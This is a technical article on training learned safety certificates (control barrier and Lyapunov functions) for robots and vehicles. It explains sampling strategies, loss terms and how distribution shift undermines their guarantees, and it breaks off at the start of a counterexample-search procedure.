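# Collecting Training Data for Learned Safety Certificates, and the Problem of Distribution Shift

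## What does a safety certificate learn from a training sample?

In control engineering, a safety certificate is a function of a system's state that proves the system stays out of danger, provided the function has certain properties everywhere they are required. Engineers have written such functions by hand for cruise control, quadrotors and walking robots, but hand design does not scale well. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022), a survey of the field, describes it as a matter of effort, intuition and luck. The main automatic alternative, sum-of-squares optimisation, handles only systems with polynomial equations and needs a very large amount of computation as they grow. Since about 2018, researchers have therefore trained neural networks as certificates.

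Training uses a finite set of sampled states, but the proof requires the certificate's properties to hold at every state in some region. How useful the result is therefore depends on which states were sampled and how well they match the states the system encounters in use. A mismatch between the two is called distribution shift.

### The system and its dangerous states

The *state* x is the list of numbers that fully describes the system at one moment, such as its position and speed. The *control* u is the input the controller chooses, within limits, such as a motor torque or a steering angle. The *dynamics*, dx/dt = f(x, u), give the state's rate of change from the state and the control. The *unsafe set* contains the states that count as failure, such as those where a robot overlaps an obstacle.

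The example throughout is a vehicle heading for a wall. Its state consists of its distance d to the wall and its speed v towards it. The control is the acceleration u, which ranges from −a (full braking) to +a. The unsafe set is d < 0, so a vehicle that stops just touching the wall is still safe. Full braking takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the vehicle travels v²/(2a) before stopping. It can stay safe only if d is at least that distance, which is 4 m when v = 4 m/s and a = 2 m/s².

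A set of states is *control-invariant* if some allowed control can keep the system inside it forever. The states with d ≥ v²/(2a) form such a set. The set of states with d ≥ 0 is not control-invariant, because a vehicle 1 m from the wall at 4 m/s is in the set but leaves it about a quarter of a second later, however hard it brakes.

### Barrier functions and the safety filter

A *barrier function* h assigns one number to each state. Here h is at least 0 on the safe set and negative outside it, following *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019). Some papers reverse the sign. Dawson and colleagues, for example, use h ≤ 0 on the safe side to bring out the parallel with Lyapunov functions, the energy-like functions that prove stability. Their formulas appear below with the sign reversed.

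In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo showed, for systems without a control, that trajectories stay in the set exactly when h is not falling anywhere on its boundary. The modern *control barrier function* (CBF) extends this test to the interior and adds the control. A function h is a CBF if at every state of the region in question some allowed control achieves

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, commonly γh for a positive constant γ. This inequality is the *certificate condition*. Deep inside the set h may fall quickly, and the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero at the boundary. Ames and colleagues give the theorem that makes h a certificate: any sufficiently smooth controller that always picks a control meeting the condition keeps the system in the set, provided that the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary. The extension to the interior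 also matters for training. Randomly chosen states almost never lie exactly on a boundary, so Nagumo's version would leave nearly every sample with nothing to test.

For the vehicle, the tempting choice is h = d. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) works through an equivalent problem and finds two faults in it. The rate of change of d is −v, which does not contain u, so the control has no immediate grip on h. And the set d ≥ 0 is not control-invariant. The repair is to subtract the stopping distance:

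h = d − v²/(2a).

Now dh/dt = −v(1 + u/a), which is exactly zero under full braking. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) uses the same form for lane keeping. It takes the sideways distance left before the car is 0.9 m off centre and subtracts the squared sideways speed divided by twice the largest allowed sideways acceleration. The speed term is unnecessary if the controller sets the velocity directly, because the vehicle can then stop instantly and its distance from the wall is a valid barrier function. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) contrasts this case with control of the acceleration.

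A CBF also yields a controller. Suppose the vehicle already has a *nominal controller*, built for its task with no assurance of safety, which outputs k(x). A *safety filter* changes that output as little as possible, by solving at each instant

minimise ½‖u − k(x)‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)).

In many mechanical systems the control u enters the dynamics linearly, so the constraint is linear in u and the problem is a small quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times a second. With a single control, the solution reduces to a formula, as *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) points out. For the moving vehicle, the formula is a cap on acceleration, u ≤ a(γh/v − 1). At 4 m/s, with a = 2 m/s² and γ = 1 per second, the cap is as follows.

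| Distance to wall | h | Highest acceleration that meets the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 8 | +2 m/s² (no restriction) |
| 8 m | 4 | 0 (hold speed) |
| 6 m | 2 | −1 m/s² |
| 4 m | 0 | −2 m/s² (full braking) |
| 3 m | −1 | −2.5 m/s² (beyond the brakes) |

If the nominal controller would hold its speed, the filter does not intervene until the distance falls to 8 m, and then it brakes progressively harder. The filter can be no better than its barrier function h. In the 2016 cruise-control study, the first barrier function enforced a following distance of 1.8 seconds' travel but did not account for limits on wheel force, and the simulated car exceeded the usual comfort limits on acceleration. The researchers had to derive further functions that included the braking limit.

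### The loss, term by term

When no formula for h is at hand, a neural network can stand in for it. Training turns each requirement on h into a penalty equal to the size of the violation and averages the penalties over the samples. Dawson and colleagues call the result the *empirical certificate loss*. For a barrier function, with weights w and a small margin ε, it reads:

```
L =  w1 · average over safe samples    of  max(0, ε − h(x))
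   + w2 · average over unsafe samples  of  max(0, ε + h(x))
   + w3 · average over all samples     of  max(0, ε − dh/dt − α(h(x)))
```

*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024), a method for training certificates for swarms of robots, uses this form with sums instead of averages and a margin of 0.02. The survey's worked example, which has no margin, trains a CBF to keep one satellite within a band of distances from another. It uses 100,000 states drawn uniformly from a six-dimensional box of positions and velocities, and weights the two label terms a hundred times as heavily as the condition.

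The safe-sample term is positive wherever h falls below ε at a state labeled "safe", and gradient descent then raises h there. The unsafe-sample term pushes h down at states labeled "unsafe". Both terms need only a state and its label, not the dynamics, the control, or a record of what happened next. On their own they would train an ordinary classifier, because neither relates the value of h at one state to its value a moment later, and the proof of safety depends on that relation.

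The condition term supplies it without a label. The term requires dh/dt, which can be obtained in two ways. If the dynamics are known, the chain rule gives dh/dt as the gradient of the network times f(x, u). If they are not, dh/dt can be estimated from two consecutive states of a trajectory. Zhang and colleagues subtract the network's output at the present state from its output at the next state and divide by the time step. For example, the vehicle at 6 m and 4 m/s, braking at 1 m/s², is at 5.605 m and 3.9 m/s a tenth of a second later. Over that time h falls from 2 to 1.8025, which gives an estimated rate of −1.975 against a true rate of −2. A state drawn in isolation has no successor, so this method requires a simulator or a recorded trajectory.

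Both routes also need a control, and the choice of control changes what the sample can show. GCBF+ trains a controller together with the certificate and uses that controller's output. In the satellite example, the penalty comes from solving the safety filter's quadratic program at each sample and measuring how far the condition must be relaxed before a solution exists. To find out whether *any* allowed control would meet the condition, it is often enough to try the extremes. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses the fact that, when the control enters linearly and its limits are flat-sided, the best control for safety lies at a corner of the allowed set. For the vehicle, that means full braking or full throttle. A recorded transition is weaker evidence because it covers only the control that was applied. If the driver held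 a steady 4 m/s at 6 m from the wall, the recorded rate is −4, well below the permitted −2, although gentle braking would have met the condition at the same state.

Enforcing the condition at "all samples" penalises even the exact certificate. At 3 m and 4 m/s, the exact certificate gives h = −1. Full braking keeps it at −1, but the condition requires it to rise by at least 1 per second. The proof of safety needs the condition only where h ≥ 0. Ames and colleagues note that enforcing it outside this set drives a system back after noise or a modelling error has pushed it out. The vehicle in this sample cannot return to the set, so training it to recover can only distort h.

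### Why zero loss is not a proof

A network can have zero empirical loss because it satisfies every certificate condition at the training samples, yet violate a condition elsewhere in the region the theorem covers. According to the survey, zero loss is therefore only statistical evidence that the certificate is valid.

A network can have zero training loss and still give a wrong certificate outside the training range, as the vehicle example shows. Suppose that every training sample has a speed of 4 m/s or less, the condition applies where h ≥ 0, and there is no margin. Suppose also that the network reproduces the exact certificate over that range and extrapolates linearly above it. The loss is zero, but at 8 m/s the network places the boundary 12 m from the wall, and the vehicle needs 16 m to stop. At 14 m, the network therefore outputs h = +2 for a vehicle that will hit the wall at 2.8 m/s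 even under full braking. One more sample at that state would have exposed the error, even without a label, because the best achievable rate of change of h there is −4 and the condition requires at least −2. The same error can occur in a gap between samples well inside the training range. Formal verification, which checks the condition over whole regions instead of at points, can close such gaps for small enough networks.

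### Why labels are not obvious

The vehicle's labels come from a formula. Most systems have no such formula, and the natural substitute, a collision check, mislabels the states that matter, where the system has not yet collided but can no longer avoid a collision. At 3 m from the wall and 4 m/s, the vehicle touches nothing, so a collision check would return "safe". Yet even under full braking, it reaches the wall one second later, still moving at 2 m/s. Zhang and colleagues warn of this problem for robots with limited acceleration, which may have no time left to stop if they move too fast.

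A wrong "safe" label does more damage than a slightly misplaced boundary. If h is at least 0 at 3 m from the wall and negative inside it, then h must fall through zero on every path from there into the wall, whatever the control, and the condition fails somewhere on each path. No valid CBF can be positive on a set that is not control-invariant. If samples cover those 3 m densely, the loss stays above zero, which at least warns whoever is training the network, but if they are sparse, the fall can occur between two samples and go unnoticed.

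Some earlier methods tried to avoid the problem by leaving a fixed margin between the states they labelled safe and the unsafe set. But the right margin depends on the state. For the vehicle it is 1 m at 2 m/s, 4 m at 4 m/s and 9 m at 6 m/s, so a fixed margin would exclude safe states at low speed or label unsafe states safe at high speed. GCBF+ instead labels a state by simulating the learned controller forward from it, and leaves doubtful states unlabelled. Its predecessor, GCBFv0, had no such step. In simulation the two performed comparably for robots whose velocity the controller sets directly, where every collision-free state is safe, but GCBFv0 did much worse on all the other types. Bad labels could explain this pattern, but GCBFv0 also trained its controller to imitate a nominal one that ignored safety, which its developers name as another possible cause.

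When the dynamics are known and the state has few dimensions, a numerical method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can compute the boundary between safe and doomed states. Derajić's dissertation uses its solutions to train networks. As in the vehicle's formula, h is the plain distance minus a correction, and the network learns only the correction. Because the correction is never negative, a state that overlaps a known obstacle is classified as unsafe however large the network's error. The network only has to learn which collision-free states are doomed.

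Training samples, with or without labels, come from three sources. *State-space sampling* draws states directly from a chosen region, without following trajectories. *On-policy collection* runs the current learned controller to gather samples, and repeats this as the controller changes. *Offline collection* uses a fixed dataset that other controllers or people produced before training began.

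## Why do the states met in use differ from the training states?

A system's *state-visitation distribution* is the share of time it spends in each state under a given controller. A different controller produces a different distribution. When a safety filter overrides the nominal controller, its learned certificate helps determine which states the system reaches next, and some of those may lie outside the training data.

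### The feedback loop

The vehicle heading for the wall can brake at 2 m/s². A cautious driver supplied the training data and, at 4 m/s, never came closer to the wall than 8 m, twice the stopping distance. The data therefore include no shorter distances at that speed. If training yields h = d − 3v²/16 instead of the exact d − v²/4, which amounts to overestimating the braking deceleration by a third, then at 4 m/s the learned boundary is 3 m from the wall instead of 4 m.

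The error cannot be detected from the driver's data. At 8 m and 4 m/s, the learned h is 5. Full braking makes h fall by 1 per second, and the certificate condition, with γ = 1 per second, allows it to fall by up to 5 per second, so the sample adds nothing to the loss. At that speed, the learned function meets the condition at every distance down to 4 m, and the records stop at 8 m.

If we replace the driver with a nominal controller that holds 4 m/s and add a filter that uses the learned h, the outcome depends on how late the filter acts.

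| Filter, all with the same learned h | Starts to brake at | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual, γ = 1 per second | 7 m | Stops in time |
| Gradual, γ = 2 per second | 5 m | Hits the wall at about 0.8 m/s |
| Waits until h = 0, then brakes fully | 3 m | Hits the wall at 2 m/s |

All three filters have zero loss on the driver's samples at 4 m/s, and all three take the vehicle to distances that the driver never recorded. This can happen even without an error in h. With the exact certificate and γ = 2, the filter would hold 4 m/s down to 6 m.

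Filters also tend to concentrate a system's time in unusual states. If the nominal controller commands a higher speed or a closer approach than h permits, the system travels along the edge of what the filter allows. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) lists limit cycles, unbounded trajectories and unwanted equilibria among the behaviours that a filter can add to a nominal controller that was stable without it. For example, a robot can come to rest in front of an obstacle if the nominal controller steers it towards a goal behind the obstacle and the filter cancels that motion. The robot then spends the rest of the run in a state that it would otherwise have crossed in one time step.

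Errors matter most where the learned h overstates how safe a state is. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned predictive models, points out that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. A safety filter optimises in this way, so it exploits these errors and allows actions that a correct h would rule out. If h understates safety, the filter intervenes earlier than necessary, which only reduces performance.

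The mismatch can also arise when training is more cautious than use. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, trained a certificate from camera images for a robot arm that had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Their certificate scores a state together with a proposed action. The usual training procedure runs only a safety policy, which tries only to avoid failure and may never grasp the bag. The certificate then learns little about actions such as dragging the bag along the table, which a filter has to judge. They therefore drew half of the training runs from a policy that attempts the task. On the real arm, with an unsafe diagonal lift as the nominal motion, the certificate trained without this mixture allowed erratic movements and spills in 20% of trials, more than the mixed version did. They plot only ten trajectories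 per method, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

### How much a mismatch can cost

Let p(x) be the density of the training samples and q(x) the density of the states met in use. Let ε be the probability that the certificate violates its condition at a state drawn from p. If q(x) is nowhere more than C times p(x), then

violation rate in use ≤ C · ε.

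This is the *change-of-measure bound*. If violations occur on 0.1% of training states and the deployed system visits those states 50 times as often, the rate in use is 5%. Strictly, C has to hold only on the violating states, but these are unknown, since known violations would have been repaired, so C has to hold over the whole region. For the cautious driver no finite C exists, because p is zero at distances below 8 m, where q is positive.

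A second version avoids the ratio. The *total variation distance* between two distributions,

TV(p, q) = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx,

is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of states. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and

violation rate in use ≤ ε + TV(p, q).

When the share of violating states rises from 0.1% to 5%, the distance must be at least 0.049. It may be much larger, since the two distributions can also differ at states where the certificate is right. If the filtered vehicle spends 30% of its time closer than the driver ever came, the distance is at least 0.3, and the bound permits a violation rate of 30% even at zero training loss. More training on the driver's data cannot lower that figure. Halving ε does halve the ratio bound, provided the training samples cover every state met in use, even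 if thinly.

Both bounds apply to single states, but a run contains many. Over 100 time steps, a rate of 0.1% means that at most 10% of runs contain a violation, while a rate of 5% means five violating steps per run on average. A violation does not necessarily lead to a collision, and counting violations ignores how large each one is. In *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety*, Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2020) account for the size of the error by turning a bound on the learning error in dh/dt into a bound on how far safety degrades.

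### The imitation-learning result

The best-known analysis of this feedback comes from imitation learning, in which a policy (a rule for choosing actions) learns to copy an expert from demonstrations. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) analyze a policy that picks a wrong action with probability ε at the states the expert visits. If each of T time steps carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the policy's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound contains T² because the policy can make its first mistake at any of T steps, and that mistake can lead to states that no demonstration covers, where the policy may keep failing for up to T more steps.

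With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound allows the equivalent of ten extra completely failed steps. If mistakes did not affect later states, the expected number of mistakes would be 0.1. The quadratic growth actually occurs in a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen, which Ross and colleagues cite, so it is not just the result of a loose proof. Each prediction in that example takes the previous one as its input, and the same values of ε and T give about 4.7 expected mistakes.

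Suppose instead that ε is the error rate at the states the learner itself visits. The extra cost is then at most uTε, where u is the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to T. But u can be as large as T, and then this bound is no better than the first.

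Both cases occur with the vehicle. If it is 8 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, holding speed for a tenth of a second too long uses up 0.4 m, and an expert can easily recover. The same delay at 4 m from the wall leaves 3.6 m, and the vehicle hits the wall at about 1.3 m/s however well the expert brakes. If every step after a crash counts as a failure, u is close to the number of steps remaining. The favourable bound therefore depends on recovery from a mistake, which is impossible at the edge of the safe set, where a certificate has to be accurate.

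To obtain a low error rate at the learner's own states, Ross and colleagues proposed *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recording.
2. Run the current policy and note the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right at each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain on the whole collection, and return to step 2.

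After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one policy in the series has an error on the states it visits that is close to the lowest any single policy could achieve on the collected data. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which is a bowl-shaped function with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss is generally not strongly convex, so the procedure is still sensible for neural certificates but lacks the theorem's guarantee.

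In a kart-racing game, more laps from the human expert did not improve ordinary imitation, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no examples of recovery. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the driver trained with DAgger no longer fell off the track. A second experiment, on the platform game *Super Mario Bros.*, closely resembles the braking example. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the imitator had no examples of what to do right next to one and often got stuck there. Imitators trained with DAgger and the other methods that revisited the learner's own states eventually learned to get free.

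The T² figure may be too optimistic for robots. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, observe that it assumes the learner will rarely choose an action other than the expert's. A learner can achieve this with chess moves but not with real numbers such as torques, which it will almost never reproduce exactly. The three authors construct stable systems in which the imitator's error in use exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor exponential in T. This result applies to every algorithm that learns only from the demonstrations and returns a smooth, simple policy. If the dynamics are unstable, no algorithm can avoid the exponential growth without further interaction. The result holds only when the learner does not know the dynamics and the expert's data are narrow. If the demonstrations spread widely enough over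 the states, plain imitation works.

### What carries over to certificates

The central lesson transfers directly. A low loss on the states one controller visits does not bound the loss on the states another visits, and the remedy is to collect samples from the states the learned controller visits. The growth rates do not transfer, for several reasons.

An imitator is trained to copy the controller that generated its data, so it stays among the training states until its first mistake. A filter instead follows the nominal controller until the constraint binds. It can therefore leave the cautious driver's states in the first second without making any error, and a small ε does not delay this.

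Much of the T² comes from counting every failed step after the first mistake, whereas for a safety certificate the usual question is whether a run ends in a collision at all. If the learned controller really did disagree with the data-collecting one at only a share ε of the states the latter visits, the chance of any disagreement within T steps would be at most Tε, or 10% in the example, even without new data. If the certificate is valid throughout the safe set, the bound does not depend on T.

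Certificates are easier to supervise than policies trained with DAgger, which needs an expert to name the right action at every visited state, including states no expert would have reached. The certificate condition can be checked at each new state without labels. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, name the absence of an expert as the key difference between their method and DAgger. They kept a hand-written barrier function h for a Segway, which limits how far and how fast it tips, and learned the error that an inaccurate model causes in dh/dt. In each round, they run an experiment, add the data to all earlier data, refit the correction and build a new filter. They argue that data recorded in advance would not be enough, because the improved controller may enter states missing from the recording. They also blend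 each new controller with the nominal one, giving the new controller more weight as trust in the model grows, so that the visited states change slowly between rounds.

A safety filter that rarely intervenes can still change the visited states a great deal. Ross and colleagues prove a lemma for a learner whose expert takes over with probability β at each step. If a run with takeovers and a run without them start alike, they stay identical until the first takeover, so their state distributions differ by at most the probability of at least one takeover. With β = 1% and 100 steps, that probability is 63%. The same argument applies to a safety filter. The shift is at most the share of runs with at least one intervention, which can be far larger than the share of time steps with an intervention.

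### When the filter upsets the policy it protects

A filter's interventions can also take the nominal controller outside its own training data. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, studied this in vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Their geometric barrier function measures the separation between two ellipsoids, one around the robot's gripper and one around the obstacle that the camera sees. Nothing in that formula comes from demonstrations, so the tests isolate the interventions' effect on the nominal controller.

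A robot arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer while an obstacle blocked the direct path. Two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, each ran 20 times per task and setting. Trained on ordinary demonstrations and run without a filter, they collided in every run. The filter removed all collisions, but π0.5 then finished only 5% of its runs on either task, and GR00T N1.5 finished 40%. Without the filter, π0.5 had finished 45% of its drawer runs. The filter had pushed the arm into positions from which the policy had not learned to continue.

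The proposed remedy is to vary the demonstrations. Every policy was trained on the same 50 ordinary demonstrations plus 150 more. In the "diverse" set, the operator reached the goal by curved or offset paths with no obstacles present. In the "multimodal" set, the operator steered around real obstacles by several routes. With the filter on, the diverse set raised safe completion to between 65% and 75%, and the multimodal set to between 75% and 90%. With the number of demonstrations held fixed, π0.5 did better on the sponge task when the data contained more avoidance routes, so variety accounts for at least part of the gain. This fits the exception that Simchowitz and colleagues prove for widely spread data.

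Huang and colleagues support the remedy with a proposition. Let p₀ be the state distribution of the ordinary demonstrations, p₁ that of the new ones, and q that of the filtered robot in use. If p₁ is closer to q than p₀ is, in total variation, then any mixture of p₀ and p₁ is also closer to q than p₀ alone. This follows from the triangle inequality. For example, if p₀ were 0.8 from q and p₁ were 0.5 from q, a dataset with three quarters new demonstrations would be at most 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.575 from q.

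The proposition is correct, but it assumes that the new demonstrations are closer to q, which nobody can check before deployment. It also treats q as fixed, although retraining changes the policy, and the changed policy visits different states under the same filter. The conclusion depends more on the experiments, which are small enough that a 5% success rate is one run in 20.

Removing a filter changes which states a policy visits, just as adding one does. Training on varied data did not replace the filter. Without it, π0.5 avoided collisions on the sponge task in 80% of runs after diverse training and 65% after multimodal training. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%. *CBF-RL* (2025) also reports that a policy trained with a filter, but without any reward for safe behaviour, performed well with the filter on and much worse with it off.

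### Changes that the controller does not cause

The distribution of states visited depends on more than the controller. The table lists the main kinds of shift, with the exact certificate h = d − v²/4 in each case.

| What changes | Example for the vehicle | Effect on the exact certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | A filter replaces the cautious driver | Still valid, at new states |
| Environment | The vehicle now joins the road 5 m from the wall | Still valid, at new states |
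| Dynamics | A wet road halves the braking to 1 m/s² | Wrong: the boundary at 4 m/s moves from 4 m to 8 m |
| Sensors | The distance reading is 1 m too long | Wrong input: h reaches zero at a true 3 m |
| Number of agents | A second vehicle stops in the gap | Incomplete: h takes no account of the second vehicle |

On-policy collection addresses the first row. It makes the samples match the states the learned controller reaches on the old, dry road, but it gives no information about a wet road. In the last three rows, the old samples are both too few and misleading. A state 6 m from the wall at 4 m/s was safe on the dry road but is doomed on the wet one, so its old label is now wrong. The bounds above do not cover this case, because they assume that the certificate condition stays the same and only the frequency of states changes.

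In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) measured how a changed environment affects policies that learned from their own runs. Their robot, a four-legged Unitree Go2 with a laser scanner that reaches 5 m, has to cross a field of obstacles. At each moment, a filter computes a stopping manoeuvre and checks 20 points along it against up to 120 scanner readings, so that the robot always has room to stop. The policy trains with this filter in place, on five maps with round obstacles of one size.

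The researchers then froze the policy and ran it for 500 episodes on each of three new simulated maps. The low-shift map has more obstacles, still in rows, and swaps the start and goal. The medium-shift map narrows the passages between rows. The high-shift map adds obstacles of other sizes, a square one, and tighter gaps. The comparison methods included *CBF-RL*, a navigation method called SEA-Nav, and a filter that uses only the present state. Another version used the same combined safety condition as SAFTER but solved for the control numerically instead of by formula.

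| Success rate with the filter on | Training maps | Low shift | Medium shift | High shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFTER | 99.7% | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% |
| Same condition, numerical solver | not reported | 99.4% | 75.0% | 67.4% |
| Present state only, by formula | 90.1% | 69.0% | 48.4% | 33.8% |
| *CBF-RL* | 84.8% | 61.2% | 46.2% | 31.0% |
| SEA-Nav | 91.2% | 93.8% | 50.6% | 0.0% |

Every method succeeded much less often on the high-shift map, even though each policy had trained on states it visited itself. SEA-Nav did as well on the low-shift map as in training but failed every episode on the high-shift map, so good results under mild shift don't rule out severe failure under a larger one. The numerical version did slightly better than SAFTER at low and high shift, although Cinun and Hu describe SAFTER as outperforming the baselines. The gap at high shift is smaller than the spread of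 about ten points between evaluation runs. Looking ahead to a safe stop clearly helped in all three environments, but the formula beat the solver only at medium shift.

SAFTER's safety theorem is consistent with a failure rate of 38.6%, because the theorem applies to an idealised continuous-time model with checks at selected moments, while the robot updates its commands ten times a second using limited scanner data. The failure count also includes falls and contact with the outer wall. The filter builds a new barrier from each scan, so the new maps do not take it outside a training set, though they could do so with a learned certificate.

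Two further tests separate the effect of the data from the effect of what the policy learns from them. In the first, training ignored how the filter's correction depends on the proposed command, while the filter worked as before, and success at high shift fell from 61.4% to 6.2%. In the second, the researchers removed a reward that discouraged the policy from triggering the filter. Success rose to 94.4% at medium shift and 76.2% at high shift, but fell to 95.6% at low shift. A plausible explanation is that, with the reward, the policy learns to avoid interventions in ways that suit the training maps but not unfamiliar ones.

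## What if samples are drawn from the whole state space?

State-space sampling avoids the feedback loop between controller and data because the samples do not depend on any controller. The usual procedure is to draw states uniformly from a box. Dawson and colleagues drew 100,000 states this way for their satellite and 10,000 for an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must balance upright and whose state is its angle and angular speed. In the vehicle example, a box that extends to 20 m and 8 m/s includes all the close approaches missing from the cautious driver's records.

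Sampling from the whole state space requires a model of the dynamics, or a simulator that can start from any state. Collecting the sample "3 m from the wall at 4 m/s" with a real vehicle would mean hitting the wall. A simulator avoids this problem, but some states in a box-shaped sampling region may be physically impossible, such as a robot arm with its elbow inside its own base.

### How thinly uniform samples spread

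A grid with ten values per variable has 100 points in two dimensions, a million in six and 10¹² in twelve, the usual number of state variables for a drone that moves and turns freely. Checking the twelve-dimensional grid at a million points per second would take more than eleven days. Random sampling lets the user choose the number of samples, but a fixed number of samples becomes sparse just as quickly as the number of dimensions grows. The last column of the table assumes that the deployed system stays within the middle 30% of each variable's range.

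| State variables | Grid with ten values each | Values per variable in a grid of 100,000 points | Uniform samples, out of 100,000, in the region of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 316 | 9,000 |
| 6 | 1 million | about 7 | 73 |
| 12 | 1 trillion | between 2 and 3 | most likely none |

The change-of-measure bound also weakens as the dimension grows. Uniform sampling gives every state in the box some weight, so the ratio C is finite, unlike in the cautious driver's case. If the system spreads its time evenly over the region of use, the same figures give a C of 11 in two dimensions, about 1,400 in six and about 1.9 million in twelve. A violation rate of 0.1% over the box then guarantees a rate of at most 1.1% in use with two variables, but with six the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

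Samples near the safety boundary are even scarcer. In the vehicle's box, about 1% of uniform samples fall within 10 cm of the true boundary. That is 100 samples out of 10,000, enough to trace a curve. In a six-dimensional system, the boundary is a five-dimensional surface. If 1% of 100,000 samples fall near it, those 1,000 samples provide only about four values per dimension.

Many samples are states that a correctly filtered system never reaches. In about 27% of the vehicle's box, the vehicle has not yet hit the wall but can no longer avoid it. Enforcing the certificate condition only where h ≥ 0 stops these samples from distorting h, but they are still wasted. No theory yet predicts how many samples a given system needs, and Dawson and colleagues describe current practice as a matter of intuition and experience.

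### Checking the space between grid points

Checking the certificate condition on a grid can also prove that it holds between the grid points, if its slack cannot change too quickly. Let the slack r(x) be the highest achievable dh/dt at x plus α(h(x)), so the condition holds wherever r ≥ 0. Suppose r has *Lipschitz constant* L, meaning its values at two states never differ by more than L times the distance between them. If every state in the region lies within a distance τ of some grid point, and r ≥ Lτ at every grid point, then r ≥ 0 throughout the region.

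Suppose the vehicle's certificate is h = d − v²/3, which assumes braking of 1.5 m/s² although the brakes can deliver 2 m/s². At the boundary, full braking makes h rise by v/3 per second, so the slack there is v/3. With γ = 1 per second, L is about 5.1 over the box. A grid with steps of 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s has about 16,000 points, and every state is within 0.071 of a grid point, so the check requires a slack of 0.36. The check succeeds at speeds above about 1.4 m/s but fails near the boundary at lower speeds, where the slack is too small. Halving the steps roughly halves that speed but takes four times as many points in two dimensions, or 64 times as many in six.

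The exact certificate, h = d − v²/4, fails this check on any grid. Even full braking only keeps h constant at the boundary, so there is no slack to cover the gap between grid points. A cautious certificate is therefore more likely to pass a Lipschitz check. For neural networks, the check is often stricter than necessary, because L is hard to compute and the available estimates can be far too high. If the check runs only after training, as is common, it also can't be used to decide where to sample during training.

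### Growing the sampled region from a safe core

*The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) puts the check inside the training loop and uses it to decide where to sample next. The method starts with a fixed controller and trains a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at a target state, positive elsewhere, and must fall at every time step. Low values of V are safe, the reverse of h. If V falls throughout the set where V ≤ c, a system that starts in that set never leaves it and eventually settles at the target. The largest set of starting states from which this happens is the controller's *region of attraction*, and the method aims to certify as much of it as possible.

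Their procedure repeats five steps:

1. Find the largest c for which a Lipschitz check on a grid proves that V falls throughout the set V ≤ c. This set is the safe core.
2. Draw states from the larger set V ≤ αc, where α is a number above 1.
3. Simulate the controller from each state for T time steps. Label the state "safe" if it starts or ends in the core, and "unsafe" otherwise.
4. Adjust the network so that V is below a fixed threshold at the safe samples and above it at the unsafe ones, with a heavy penalty if V fails to fall at a safe sample.
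5. Return to step 1 with the new V.

The labels are cautious, in that a safe state can be labeled "unsafe" at first. Suppose the vehicle's controller always brakes fully, the core contains every state at 1 m/s or less from which the vehicle can stop, and each simulation lasts one second. A vehicle that starts 3 m from the wall at 3 m/s slows to 1 m/s and is still 1 m from the wall, so its starting state is labeled "safe". A vehicle that starts at 6 m and 4 m/s can also stop in time, but after one second it is still moving at 2 m/s, which is outside the core, so its starting state is labeled "unsafe". Once the core has grown to include speeds up to 3 m/s, the same simulation ends inside it and the label changes to "safe". A vehicle that starts at 3 m and 4 m/s hits the wall, so its starting state remains "unsafe" however much the core grows.

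Richards and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to stop it from falling once it tilts past a certain angle. Their network had three layers of 64 units. After 18 rounds, the core covered most of the true region of attraction, more than they could prove with a quadratic function or a sum-of-squares polynomial. The polynomial method could not represent the torque limit, so it produced a function suited to a stronger motor than the pendulum had.

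The core can stop growing or even shrink, because an update that improves V in one place can make it worse in another, and the procedure does not guarantee that the core will ever fill the region of attraction. This can reduce coverage without compromising safety, since each core passes the check before anyone relies on it. The larger obstacle is the grid in step 1, which limits the method to systems with few state variables, even though the training samples lie close to the core.

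### Searching for counterexamples

Another way to choose samples is to look for the states where the current certificate is wrong. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, alternate between a *learner*, which trains a controller and a Lyapunov function together, and a *falsifier*, which searches the region for a violation. *PolarNet* (2026) describes this joint training as the common scheme for neural Lyapunov control, and several of the methods it lists use a falsifier. The procedure runs as follows:

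1. Draw a few hundred random states and train both functions on them.
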